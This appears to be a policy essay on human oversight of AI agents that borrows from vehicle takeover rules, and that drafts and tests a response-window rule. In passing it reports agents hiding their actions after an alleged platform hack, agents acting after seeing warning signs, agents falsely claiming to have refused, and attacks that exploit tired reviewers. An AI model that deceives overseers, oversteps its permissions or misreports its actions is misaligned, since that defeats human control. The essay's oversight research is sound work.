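IMDA recommends that requests for approval during a task be short and clear and explain the risk. Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, for example, describes a complicated database command in plain language as a backup that won't change the original data. It can also ask again if a command the user has already allowed comes back with a suspicious addition. This addresses a weakness of broad standing permissions like those many Claude Code users have set.

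### Checking the people who check

IMDA goes further than Article 14 on evidence. It advises organisations to audit their overseers regularly, using measures such as the *override rate*, the share of actions a person rejects or changes. A low rate may mean the person is approving everything automatically. IMDA also suggests tracking how long people take to respond, as Mitchell and colleagues do, and looking for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. Tracking response times does not entitle overseers to a set period in which to respond.

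The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an overseer reviews 500 requests and rejects one. The overseer may have done a perfect job if only one request was harmful, but missed at least four if five were. Planting errors would make the audit more informative, because the organisation would know how many of them there were to catch.

IMDA suggests that organisations could require overseers to write a justification before approving or rejecting high-risk actions. This tests their attention at the time of the decision, much as a car checks the driver's gaze at the handover. But overseers could paste in the same sentence every time.

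A broader group reached similar conclusions at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The resulting principles, with contributions from AI companies, governments and academics, call for human decisions at set intervention points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Overseers should also be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. The ability to reverse actions matters because stopping a database job does not undo the changes it has already made.

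The group also supports *graduated autonomy*, in which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. This would save overseers' attention for the most important decisions, but the evidence for relaxing approvals would be about the agent, not its overseer. After seeing hundreds of good decisions, an overseer may be poorly prepared to deal with a mistake. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) describes automation bias as a tendency to over-trust a system that "has performed reliably in the past". An organisation that reduces approvals because of an agent's good record should therefore also test whether its overseers can still catch mistakes.

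### Models that must accept shutdown

Microsoft has taken a different approach by drafting rules for how its own models behave. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, would require them never to resist correction or shutdown. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said the discussion about AI safety was urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The agents had sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

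The code would treat any breach of its rules as a failure, even if the model completed its task. If the employee's agent needed permission to merge two accounts but merged them without it, that would count as a failure even if the merger was correct. Training a model on that principle could weaken its incentive to bypass an overseer who is slow to answer.

An agent can also delegate work to other agents, so stopping the first one may not stop the whole job. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that sub-agents would have to obey shutdown instructions and follow limits at least as strict as those on the agent that gave them the work. Cars don't have this problem because the system that receives the driver's input is also the one driving.

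Microsoft's code of conduct has no legal force, and the company was not yet using it to train models when it published the draft. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company opened a six-week consultation and planned to release a revised version towards the end of 2026. The revised code would guide the development of models from 2027.

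A stop button works only if the agent accepts shutdown, but that does little when the overseer is absent or hasn't noticed a problem. News reports on the draft mention no minimum response time and no check on whether the overseer is ready.

| Rule | Minimum time to respond | Readiness check | If nobody responds | Evidence that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, for comparison | Normally ten seconds | Availability while driving, attentiveness at the handover | The car stops | Documents and tests before approval |
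| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | None, only awareness of automation bias | No general rule, but nobody may act on an unconfirmed biometric match | Oversight must be effective, with no set test |
| IMDA's framework | None | Written justification suggested for high-risk actions | Deny the action | Regular audits of overseers |
| Principles from the Singapore meeting | None | None | The agent pauses at set points for a decision | The agent's record can justify fewer approvals |
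| Microsoft's draft code | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### What others have borrowed from cars

A few people have already drawn on vehicle rules for ideas about AI agents, mostly about who should be liable for mistakes. In *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), the think tank Interface argues that liability for an agent's mistakes should shift towards its developer as the agent becomes more autonomous. It draws on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts responsibility away from the user while the car drives itself.

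Interface proposes five levels of agent autonomy. At the lowest, an agent does a narrow task under close supervision, and the user remains largely liable for any harm. At the highest, the agent decides how to pursue broad goals with very little human involvement, so the developer bears much more of the liability. The user would still bear some, because people might otherwise deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly. Interface also suggests that insurers compensate victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as British law provides for automated vehicles.

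Interface expects this arrangement to encourage developers to build in control points, such as user approval for payments, because giving users more control would reduce the developer's liability. But a developer could add permission prompts that users barely read and then argue that the users were in control. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this would often shift the blame to users without preventing the harm.

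Interface partly guards against this by saying that a prompt could return responsibility to a user who is "able (and required) to intervene". A court would then have to decide whether the employee on the phone was able to intervene when her agent asked about the merger. It would need to know how long she had to respond, whether she saw the message and whether the message explained the problem. Interface asks what an agent's equivalent of a car's takeover alert should be, but leaves the answer to further research.

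The brief acknowledges limits to its comparison. Cars operate in a more bounded setting than many agents and pose a more direct risk to life. When the brief was published, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the Act's liability rules worked. Britain also requires an authority to approve a self-driving car before it can be used, whereas AI agents have no comparable process. Interface therefore thinks users must take more care in choosing an agent, and developers must tell them more about its abilities and safety.

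The contributor to Futurium, the European Commission's forum, is more interested in the veto window, and asks whether three seconds' notice could guide oversight in finance or healthcare. The contributor also asks whether the notice should be longer at higher speeds or for vulnerable drivers. The second question is more promising, because a doctor who has three seconds to reject a change of medication could hardly open the patient's record. The post answers neither question and suggests no notice period for other industries.

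No law or technical standard yet seems to contain a developed proposal for a minimum time to review an AI agent's actions, though a rule for one industry or a company's internal policy could easily have escaped notice. The lack of a proposal is not evidence that the idea is bad, since most rules specific to agents are less than a year old.

### When oversight excuses a bad system

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, raises the more basic objection that people are mostly unable to do the oversight such rules expect of them. He examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that requiring oversight can therefore make matters worse. An agency can justify using a flawed algorithm because a person has the final say, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong.

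Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms, before the current generation of AI agents, but the argument applies at least as well to agents, which can take hundreds of actions in the time an official might spend on one case. A company could point to its stop button and its training on automation bias as proof that its agent was under control, even if nobody had tested whether an overseer would catch a serious mistake.

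One reply is that oversight can improve. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, agree that current rules barely address whether people can realistically do what the rules require. But they want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, for example by building interfaces that help a person regain situation awareness. This reply depends on evidence that such changes work, and so far most of them are proposals.

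It can also make sense to keep a human overseer who isn't very good at catching errors, because somebody needs the authority to stop an agent when a customer complains or a colleague notices something odd. That role doesn't require constant attention. Green's objection is strongest when a company counts the overseer as a safeguard against mistakes they are unlikely to see.

Green would require a government agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that research supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. This would be slower than adding a stop button, and small agencies might struggle to pay for the research. Still, Anthropic's experiment shows that such research is feasible. An agency that wanted to rely on similar permission prompts would have to explain why a safeguard that missed most dangerous commands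 was good enough.

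## What the cases share and whether AI agents meet the same conditions

A company that relies on an overseer could copy the car's response window only if AI agents resemble cars in the ways that make the window work. The table compares the car with the other arrangements for bringing a person back to a machine, with Claude Code's Manual mode as the example of a permission prompt.

| Case | Trigger | Length | Default on silence | Readiness check | Evidence required |
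|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The car nears its limits, develops a fault or finds the driver unavailable | Normally at least 10 s | The car stops | Availability while driving, attentiveness at the handover | Documents, track tests and road tests before approval |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | The driver looks away or lets go of the wheel | At most 18 s (eyes) or 30 s (hands) before a stop begins | The car stops | Eyes and hands | Documents and tests before approval |
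| Locomotive alerter | The engineer moves no control for a set time | 2,400 ÷ speed in mph, in seconds, before the alarm | The train stops | The alarm is itself the check | Brake test before departure |
| Trading halt | Prices move too far | 5 minutes for a stock, 15 for the market | Trading resumes | None | SEC approval of the rules, then monitoring reports |
| Agent permission prompt | The agent proposes a certain type of action | No limit | The action does not happen | None | None specific to prompts |

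The durations measure different things. The ten seconds is a minimum, the limits for assisted driving are maximums, and the alerter's formula sets the gap between checks. The assisted-driving limits may change, since GlobalAutoRegs lists an April 2026 proposal to let cars withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads.

In every case, the rules set in advance what happens if no one responds. But only Regulation No. 157 guarantees a minimum response time to one particular person who was free to look away. The employee on the phone to her supplier is in the same position, so Regulation No. 157 is the case to compare with AI agents.

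No regulator seems to have listed the conditions that make the car's response window work. The seven below are original analysis, inferred from the vehicle rules and the experiments with drivers, and so are the judgements about how well agents meet them:

1. The system recognises when it needs a person.
2. It can continue safely while it waits.
3. It can stop safely if nobody answers.
4. The person can understand the situation in the time available.
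5. One person attends to one machine.
6. The system can observe whether the person is ready.
7. An authority can test all of this before approving the product.

### Knowing when to ask

A car can measure many of its own limits. Under the United Nations regulation, it continuously checks itself for faults and monitors how far its sensors can reliably detect objects. An AI agent's limits are often gaps in what people have told it, which are harder to measure.

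In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. They removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. One task was to count "quick pit stops", without a definition of "quick". The agents could ask a simulated human for the missing facts.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given every fact, but 39% when it had to work out what to ask. That 39% was the best result of the four models tested. On the software tasks, the best result fell from 85% to 9%.

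Some of this drop occurred because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent that notices each gap independently with a probability of 61% would notice all four gaps in a task about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). At 90%, it would still miss at least one gap in about a third of such tasks. The pass rate was higher than 14% partly because the agents had three attempts.

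Making the agent ask all its questions at the start wouldn't solve this, because most of the gaps become visible only once the work is under way. When Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database, it found only 11% of them.

Agents also ask about things that don't matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested agents on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32–41% of similarly worded facts that would not.

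The agent also has to hold back when it finds a problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 tasks, each in two versions. The agent should carry out the first version, but a single change in the second means it should refuse or ask. An agent passed only if it handled both versions correctly, so one that always asked would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

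Two findings are worrying for anyone who wants agents to issue their own transition demands. The models were no more cautious about actions that would change something than about requests for information. And when the warning sign appeared only during the work, in 74% of the failures the agent saw it and went ahead anyway.

There are reasons to expect improvement. Developers have released newer models since both experiments, and Trinh and colleagues trained a much smaller model to ask better questions, and the gains carried over between software and database work. Claude Opus 4.7 also held back in 79% of the cases where it should have, but it was worse at carrying out the tasks it should have done.

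Developers can also take some of the decision away from the agent, as Manual mode does. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes enforcing an agent's limits from outside it. This works for actions that somebody can list in advance. It wouldn't catch the agent that guesses what "quick" means, because running a database query looks harmless.

Agents therefore meet this condition fairly well for listed actions and poorly for missing information. Assisted driving has a similar weakness, and the 2024 text of Regulation No. 171 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires manufacturers to document any limit the car cannot detect and justify why the car is safe anyway. Agent developers could do the same for limits their agents cannot detect.

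### Waiting without causing harm

Waiting is much easier for most agents than for a car, because an agent can usually do nothing while it waits. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design includes checkpoints where the software pauses until a person gives permission or supplies information.

Other work continues while an agent waits for approval. Suppose the employee approves an account merger four hours after her agent asked. A colleague may have issued a new invoice on one of the accounts in the meantime, so her approval would apply to a version of the records that no longer exists.

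Regulation No. 171 deals with a similar problem when a car proposes a manoeuvre. Even after the driver confirms it, the car must not begin the manoeuvre unless the path is clear and the reason for it still exists. An agent could make a similar check after a late approval and ask again if anything important has changed.

An agent that keeps working while it waits for an answer can also make that answer less useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that handing a decision to a person helps most before the agent commits itself, and may help less as side effects build up. If the agent assumes the two accounts belong to the same customer and sends a combined bill, a "no" an hour later comes too late to prevent it. The agent can safely continue only with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

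For some jobs even a short wait is harmful. An intruder in a company's network can keep going while the agent defending it waits for a person to respond. Like a car facing an imminent collision, the agent needs advance permission to take some protective action, and the person can deal with what comes afterwards.

So most office work meets this condition more easily than driving does, and urgent work may not meet it at all.

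### Stopping halfway

If an agent stops partway through editing a report, the worst result is usually an unfinished paragraph. The earlier version is still there, and the overseer can pick up the work the next day.

By contrast, stopping a database migration halfway can be worse than either finishing it or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old system to a new one and stops after 6,000. If the billing program already reads only from the new system, the other 4,000 customers won't receive a bill.

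Engineers can often design a safe stop for such a job. Databases let them group changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. They could move the records in batches of 500, each as one transaction, and keep the billing program reading from both systems until the move is finished. The agent could then stop between any two batches without losing any bills. If each batch takes four minutes, the agent may need up to four minutes to reach a safe stop.

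A transaction cannot undo a sent email or a payment, though, so the order of the steps also matters. In one *AgentAbstain* task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven of the models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. If they had paused before cancelling, the user would still have had a ticket.

An agent should finish or undo its current step before pausing if stopping immediately would leave anyone worse off than if it had never started. Someone who understands the job has to identify such steps beforehand, because an agent that has just met an unexpected problem is in a poor position to do so.

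People also have to know that the agent has stopped, as a car shows by turning on its hazard lights. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs in which agents should have held back, the agents took no harmful action but never said that they were refusing or needed an answer. An overseer could easily take that silence to mean the job was done.

Many agent tasks therefore have a safe stop, and engineers can create one for many others. These stops are less reliable than the car's because nobody has to prove they exist before the agent starts work.

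### Understanding hours of work

A driver who looks up from a magazine can see most of what they need to know through the windows and in the mirrors, but ten seconds is probably still too short for many drivers to understand it. Someone overseeing an AI agent may need to know what it did hours ago, which they can't learn by glancing at the screen.

Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and Claude Code jobs that lasted several days. An agent that took one action every ten seconds for 25 hours would take 9,000 actions. An overseer who spent five seconds on each would need 12.5 hours to review them all. A response window of seconds, or even minutes, would be too short for that review.

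The overseer rarely needs the whole record. To decide whether to merge two accounts, the employee needs to see the accounts, the invoices and the reason the accounts look like duplicates. An agent can put these on one screen, which is far more than a car can show a driver in ten seconds. If the agent can wait, she can also take twenty minutes to decide.

However, the agent that prepares this summary may itself have misunderstood the job, and its account of its own actions can be wrong. In 2.6% of the runs in which they should have held back, Liu and colleagues' agents acted and then claimed to have refused. A summary should therefore include evidence from outside the agent, such as the database's log of changes.

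*From Questions to Decisions* includes a small study suggesting that an overseer's answer can also fail to give the agent what it needs, even when the answer is prompt and in good faith. The study covered 79 sessions with 19 participants. In 43% of cases where an agent proposed an incorrect plan, the person's reply left out the fact that would have corrected it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains why an agent shouldn't decide when to ask a person based on its own uncertainty alone. It should also consider how well the person would make the decision and how disruptive the interruption would be. The employee knows whether two customers are the same company, but she may have no idea whether a database change will slow down the website. Asking her about the website would take up her attention and produce a guess.

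Agents can meet this condition when they send a narrow question, with the evidence attached, to somebody who knows the answer, but not when they finish a 25-hour job and ask whether everything looks all right.

### One overseer, many agents

A driver responding to a transition demand has only one vehicle to think about, but an agent's overseer may be running ten other agents, each of which may have delegated work to more. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe teams of agents that split large software projects among parallel workers.

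This doesn't necessarily rule out good oversight. A driverless car can wait for a slow answer from its remote helper, and an overseer could likewise handle a queue of requests from agents, as long as every agent can wait safely. Having one person for each machine matters mainly when there is a deadline.

When requests must be answered by a deadline, the number that arrive on an ordinary day is a poor guide to how many people a company needs, because many can arrive at once. If a supplier's payment system fails, twenty agents that depend on it may all ask for help within a minute, and a single overseer will answer the twentieth late, even if they work quickly. Each request may also concern a different job, so the overseer has to understand a new situation each time.

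Agents generally don't meet this condition unless a company chooses to impose it. They need it for work with a short deadline, but not for work that can wait in a queue.

### Seeing whether the overseer is ready

Readiness checks usually measure something easier to detect than readiness. The US railway rules, in OMB.report's copy of *49 CFR 229*, define an alerter as a device to promote "continuous, active locomotive engineer attentiveness", but the device detects only the use of controls.

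A computer can detect similar signs, such as typing, scrolling or an open approval window. These are reasonable evidence that the overseer is available, and a company could add a camera to check where they are looking. But looking at a command doesn't show that the overseer understands it. One of Anthropic's testers read a dangerous command and failed to see the danger, which better gaze tracking would not have prevented.

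A paused agent can check its overseer's attention by asking a question, which isn't practical with a driver at 130 km/h. For example, it can ask which of the two accounts has the larger unpaid balance. Somebody who hasn't opened the records will probably get this wrong. But the question tests only one fact, and people might learn to find that fact and ignore the rest, so a company should measure whether asking such questions helps people catch planted errors.

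The vehicle rules also restrict the car when evidence about the driver is missing. A driver can't switch on automated lane keeping unless the car has confirmed that they are available. Under Regulation No. 171, an assisted car that temporarily can't detect whether the driver is looking away must not leave its lane. An AI agent could likewise take only reversible steps when it has no recent sign that its overseer is present.

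Availability is therefore about as easy to observe in an office as in a car, and possibly easier. Neither setting has a direct measure of understanding, and an overseer usually has more to understand than a driver.

### Testing before approval

A vehicle authority approves a defined product, and the United Nations regulation provides for an identification number for the approved system's software. An agent is harder to define because its developer may replace the underlying model and its user may connect new tools or grant broad standing permissions. A test might therefore be a poor guide to the agent a company is using a few days later. Also, no general authority approves agents before companies can use them.

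The mechanical parts of a response window would still be easy to test. Before a train leaves its initial terminal, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the railway to test the locomotive's alerter by letting the timer run out so that the brakes come on. A company could test an agent in much the same way by leaving a request unanswered and checking that the agent waits, stops safely and reports that it has stopped, and could repeat the test after every update.

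Testing judgement is harder, but the two benchmarks show that it is feasible. Liu and colleagues can generate new tasks automatically, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. A model may still behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

The larger gap concerns the human overseers. Trinh and colleagues used a language model in place of a person, which is cheap and gives consistent answers. But in *From Questions to Decisions*, an ordinary simulated user left out the correcting fact in only 7% of replies, compared with 43% for real people. An authority that tested agents only with simulated overseers could therefore approve an arrangement that works much worse with human ones. Calibrating the simulation on recorded human replies brought it closer to real behaviour, so authorities could collect some human data first and then use simulations for most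 of the testing.

Monitoring would also need to follow approval, as in the stock market, where the LULD Plan specifies data for quarterly reports. Agents currently meet this condition only in part. An inspector could test the timer and the stop today, but convincingly testing the agent and its overseer together would take much more work.

### Which tasks qualify

Whether an AI agent meets the same conditions depends more on the task than on the agent. The same agent can edit a document and later move a customer database. The table covers the conditions that vary most between tasks, for the case of one overseer following one agent.

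| Task | Can it wait? | Is there a safe stop? | Can the overseer understand it in time? | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a document with saved versions | Yes | Almost anywhere | Yes, by comparing versions | Good |
| Merging customer records, with backups | Yes, if the agent rechecks them | Between mergers | Yes, one doubtful case at a time | Good |
| Changing a flight | Until the seat or fare disappears | Before the cancellation | Yes | Good if it asks early |
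| Migrating a large database | Sometimes | Only at planned points | Only with technical knowledge | Partial |
| Writing software for 25 hours | Usually | Usually, before the software goes into use | Not all of it | Partial |
| Defending a network during an attack | No | Often not | Rarely | Poor |

Even in tasks that fit well, the agent may not realise it should ask. A company can partly make up for this by requiring approval for particular actions, such as cancelling a ticket or merging accounts with unpaid invoices.

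The tasks that fit best are not always the ones that most need a minimum response time. A guaranteed ten minutes would add nothing when an agent is editing a document and can wait until the overseer comes back, and an agent under attack can't wait that long. A minimum is most useful when there is a real deadline that is still some way off. For example, if an airline will hold a seat until six o'clock, an agent could ask for approval at one minute to six and technically have consulted its user. A required half-hour window would make it ask by half past five.

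## A response-window rule for AI agents, drafted and tested

A half-hour window would help the person booking the flight only if the agent also took no action without an answer. The draft rule below therefore adapts both the wait and the car's other duties to AI agents. It is an original illustration for testing the idea, and no regulator has proposed it.

1. The developer must declare in advance which types of action open a response window. These must include every action that is hard to reverse and could cause serious harm. Linked actions count as one.
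2. Before such an action, the agent must ask its overseer and allow a minimum time for an answer. The developer sets the minimum for each type of action and must show, in tests with people like the intended overseers, that they can understand the request and decide in that time. An answer ends the window early.
3. If nobody answers, the agent must not take the action. It must pause in a safe state that the developer has declared, and report that it has stopped.
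4. The agent may start a job only if its overseer is available, and must keep checking while it works. An approval counts only if there is evidence that the overseer has looked at the relevant information.
5. The agent may act without waiting only if delay would cause serious harm, and only by using protective measures that the developer has declared and the overseer's organisation has accepted.
6. The system must log every request, response, time-out and emergency action, and protect the log against tampering.

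| Clause | Vehicle source | Change for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Triggers | Regulation No. 157: the manufacturer declares the situations that lead to a transition demand | The trigger is the harm an action could do, as well as the system's limits |
| 2. Window | Regulation No. 157: "sufficient time" and the ten-second minimum; the safety case in Regulation No. 185 | No common number, so the developer must justify each one |
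| 3. Silence | Regulation No. 157: the minimum risk manoeuvre | The safe stopping point depends on the job |
| 4. Readiness | Regulation No. 157: availability before and during the drive, attentiveness at the handover | The check concerns records opened or questions answered, not gaze |
| 5. Emergencies | Regulation No. 157: the emergency manoeuvre | The organisation must agree to the measures |
| 6. Log | Regulation No. 157: the data recorder | The log also shows what information the overseer had |

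The data recorder is a useful model for the log. Under UNECE Regulation No. 157, the car must record each transition demand and its cause, each takeover and each minimum risk manoeuvre, with times accurate to within a second. An investigator can therefore work out how long a driver took to respond. The car must also identify the software version in use. The driver can't switch the system on unless the recorder is working, and an agent's log would need the same protection, or a developer could lose the records of the requests that went wrong.

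The draft has no fixed minimum because there is too little evidence to choose one. Once the logs show how long people spend on common types of request, such as payments, a regulator could add a minimum for each type.

Software outside the agent should enforce the clauses. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype that does something similar, and in tests it blocked every proposed action that exceeded the agents' permissions. But the prototype approved its own review requests automatically, so the tests did not measure human judgement. Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted protocol for how an agent should pause, what it should show the reviewer and how it should resume.

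### Deciding what counts as hard to reverse

A developer needs a consistent way to identify the actions in clause 1. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Act freely |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
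| Compensable | A further action puts things right at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person or an outside process is needed, or the effort has no clear limit | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without approval |

The draft would open a response window for the last two classes when the possible harm is serious. It would also cover large compensable actions, because a company can suffer a lot of damage before anyone compensates it.

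Classifying actions is partly a matter of opinion. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register covers 536 agent tools and labels 62% as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the register, and most of the rest were higher. A developer could therefore avoid a response window by choosing a lower class for an action, so a regulator would need to publish worked examples. Waghmare and Sufi's software sensibly treats unfamiliar actions as irreversible unless a trusted description supports a lower class.

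### Deleting customer records

Suppose the wholesale company's agent has finished merging duplicates and is ready to delete 3,000 leftover records. Under the draft, it should send the employee one request showing how many records it will delete, how it could restore them and which ones look unusual. *POLAR* (2026) describes a guard that works out recovery steps so that a person can inspect them before approving an action. The guard doesn't simulate everything that will be different after the action, so the steps could still fail.

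The company could avoid most of the risk by hiding the records and keeping a copy for 30 days. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the deletion then counts as restorable only if the system confirms the copy exists before the agent acts. The company may not be able to keep a copy if customers have asked it to erase their data.

Restoring a copy can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent editing a file and someone else editing it afterward, then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. Restoring the company's whole database from last week's copy would likewise erase this week's orders, so the agent must be able to restore individual records.

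If the employee doesn't answer, the leftovers stay where they are, which does almost no harm. The agent can wait until tomorrow, so the exact length of the window matters much less than whether she opens the unusual records before approving.

### Sending payments

Payments are a better test of the window because they often have deadlines. *SARC* (2026), a design for building legal and business rules into agents' software, includes an agent that places purchase orders. An order of €50,000 or more goes to a manager, and the system refuses it if no decision arrives within 600 seconds.

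Ten minutes is the longest the system will wait. The company sets this limit with its lawyers and the relevant business owner, but the example includes no test of whether managers can judge an order in that time. The draft rule would require the developer to find out. The developer could give managers realistic orders, some with an inflated price or the wrong bank account, and measure how many of the faulty orders they catch in five, ten and thirty minutes.

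Suppose the tests support a 30-minute window, the bank stops accepting payments at 5 p.m. and sending one takes five minutes. The agent must then ask for approval by 4:25. This follows the rule for planned events in cars, such as a motorway exit. If an invoice arrives at 4:50, the payment waits until the next day unless somebody approves it in time to send it that day.

A late fee is usually worth paying to avoid sending money to a fraudster. Missing payday would be more serious, so an agent that pays wages should ask days ahead. The company could also pre-approve small payments to regular suppliers, who would probably return a mistaken payment. A change of bank details should still open a response window, because a fraudster who had sent false details would not return the money.

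### Defending a network under attack

Suppose an intruder is copying files from a company's server at 100 megabytes a second. If the agent defending the network waited out a ten-minute window, the intruder could take another 60 gigabytes.

Clause 5 would let the agent disconnect the server immediately if the company had agreed to this beforehand. The agent should choose the protective measure that is easiest to undo, such as disconnecting a computer instead of wiping it. It would still have to open a response window before shutting down the whole company's systems.

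The safe state also has to suit the job. If nobody answers the second request, the agent should leave the server disconnected, because reconnecting it would let the intruder back in. The agent should also keep asking for a review, because the disconnected server may be holding up customers' orders.

The exception creates its own risks. An attacker might trick the agent into disconnecting the ordering system by faking an intrusion, and in a hospital, disconnecting the wrong machine could endanger patients. The developer therefore can't write the list of emergency measures alone. The log would let the organisation check afterwards whether the emergencies were real.

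### How many overseers a company needs

Even a well-chosen window fails if the overseer is busy with other requests. Suppose twelve agents each raise two requests an hour, and a review takes two minutes on average. One overseer then gets 24 requests an hour, which take 48 minutes to review, so they are busy 80% of the time.

The requests don't arrive at even intervals, however. A standard queueing model assumes that they arrive at random, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution) and that the overseer takes requests in order and does nothing else. If λ is the number of requests per minute and μ is the number an overseer can review per minute, then:

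- the share of time the overseer is busy is ρ = λ/μ = 0.4/0.5 = 80%
- the average wait before a review starts is ρ/(μ − λ) = 0.8/0.1 = 8 minutes
- the share of requests that wait longer than *t* minutes is ρe^(−(μ − λ)*t*), which is 49% for five minutes

If the company started a five-minute window when each request was made, nearly half of the requests would expire before anyone opened them. The share would be somewhat lower if expired requests left the queue.

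*SARC* gives the formula for several overseers sharing a queue, from which the two-overseer figures below follow.

| Arrangement | Time each overseer is busy | Average wait | Requests waiting over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 80% | 8 min | 49% |
| Two overseers | 40% | 23 s | 1% |
| One overseer, half as many requests | 40% | 1 min 20 s | 9% |
| One overseer, reviews average 2 min 15 s | 90% | 20 min | 72% |
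| Two overseers, reviews average 4 min | 80% | 7 min | 43% |

A second overseer almost eliminates the wait, because a request queues only when both people are busy. Halving the number of requests also shortens the wait a lot and doesn't require another salary.

The fourth row is more worrying because the average wait rises from eight minutes to 20 if one overseer spends just 15 seconds longer on each review. At two and a half minutes per review, the queue keeps growing. *Queue & AI* (2026) makes a related point with its own queueing model, in which congestion discourages careful work because each extra minute of scrutiny delays everything else when reviewers are short of time.

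The model overestimates waiting times if agents stop completely while they wait, because a stopped agent raises no new requests. In that case, the average wait with one overseer would be about three minutes. The model underestimates waiting times if one fault makes several agents send requests at once.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that capping the hours people spend reviewing protects them from overload but does not limit the backlog. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that when requests exceed reviewers' capacity, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The draft should include a similar duty, because a window the developer tested with an idle overseer may be far too short for a busy one.

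### Whether the delay is worth it

Delay is a reasonable concern for a company that bought an agent to save time, but the window itself need not add much, because an answer ends it. In the staffing example, a request takes about ten minutes from start to finish with one overseer and less than two and a half minutes with two. The agent can often do other work while it waits.

The number of interruptions is a bigger problem. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval policies to recordings of agents doing test tasks such as customer service. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their main policy would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A narrower policy, limited to severe actions, would have required it 1,087 times. But in the 29 successful attacks they could trace to a particular action, the main policy would have required approval for that action every time, and the narrower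 policy only nine times.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested AI reviewers, compared the time a check takes with the time a missed error would waste. If a complete check takes 27 minutes and a missed error would waste ten hours, the check is worth making when the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. If the error would waste 1,000 hours, the threshold falls to 0.045%. This supports a trigger based on the size of the harm as well as how hard it is to reverse.

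The option to undo or delay less serious actions can replace approval. *GoEX* (2024), an early design for running agents, has people check the results afterwards and relies on undo and limits on the possible damage. The agent doesn't have to wait for approval, and people can judge what it did instead of what it plans to do. This approach doesn't work for a payment that the recipient has already spent.

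A mail program can also hold an agent's email for ten minutes before sending it, and anyone can cancel it during that time. But this is a veto window, in which the action goes ahead unless someone objects, so it suits an awkward email better than a €50,000 transfer.

### People who approve by habit

More time won't help if people click "approve" without reading, and it doesn't guarantee that they will read more carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Over time, 52% of them approved a larger share of the code, while 28% approved a smaller share. The typical gap between an agent submitting its code and a person reviewing it also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Approvals may have risen because the code improved, and the longer gap may only reflect a backlog.

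Fewer triggers for human review may make oversight safer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, and when it sent only 64% of the actions, 42% did. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only that too many requests could make oversight less safe.

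An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. In the same simulation, an attack using 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions for review, but never when it sent only about a quarter of them.

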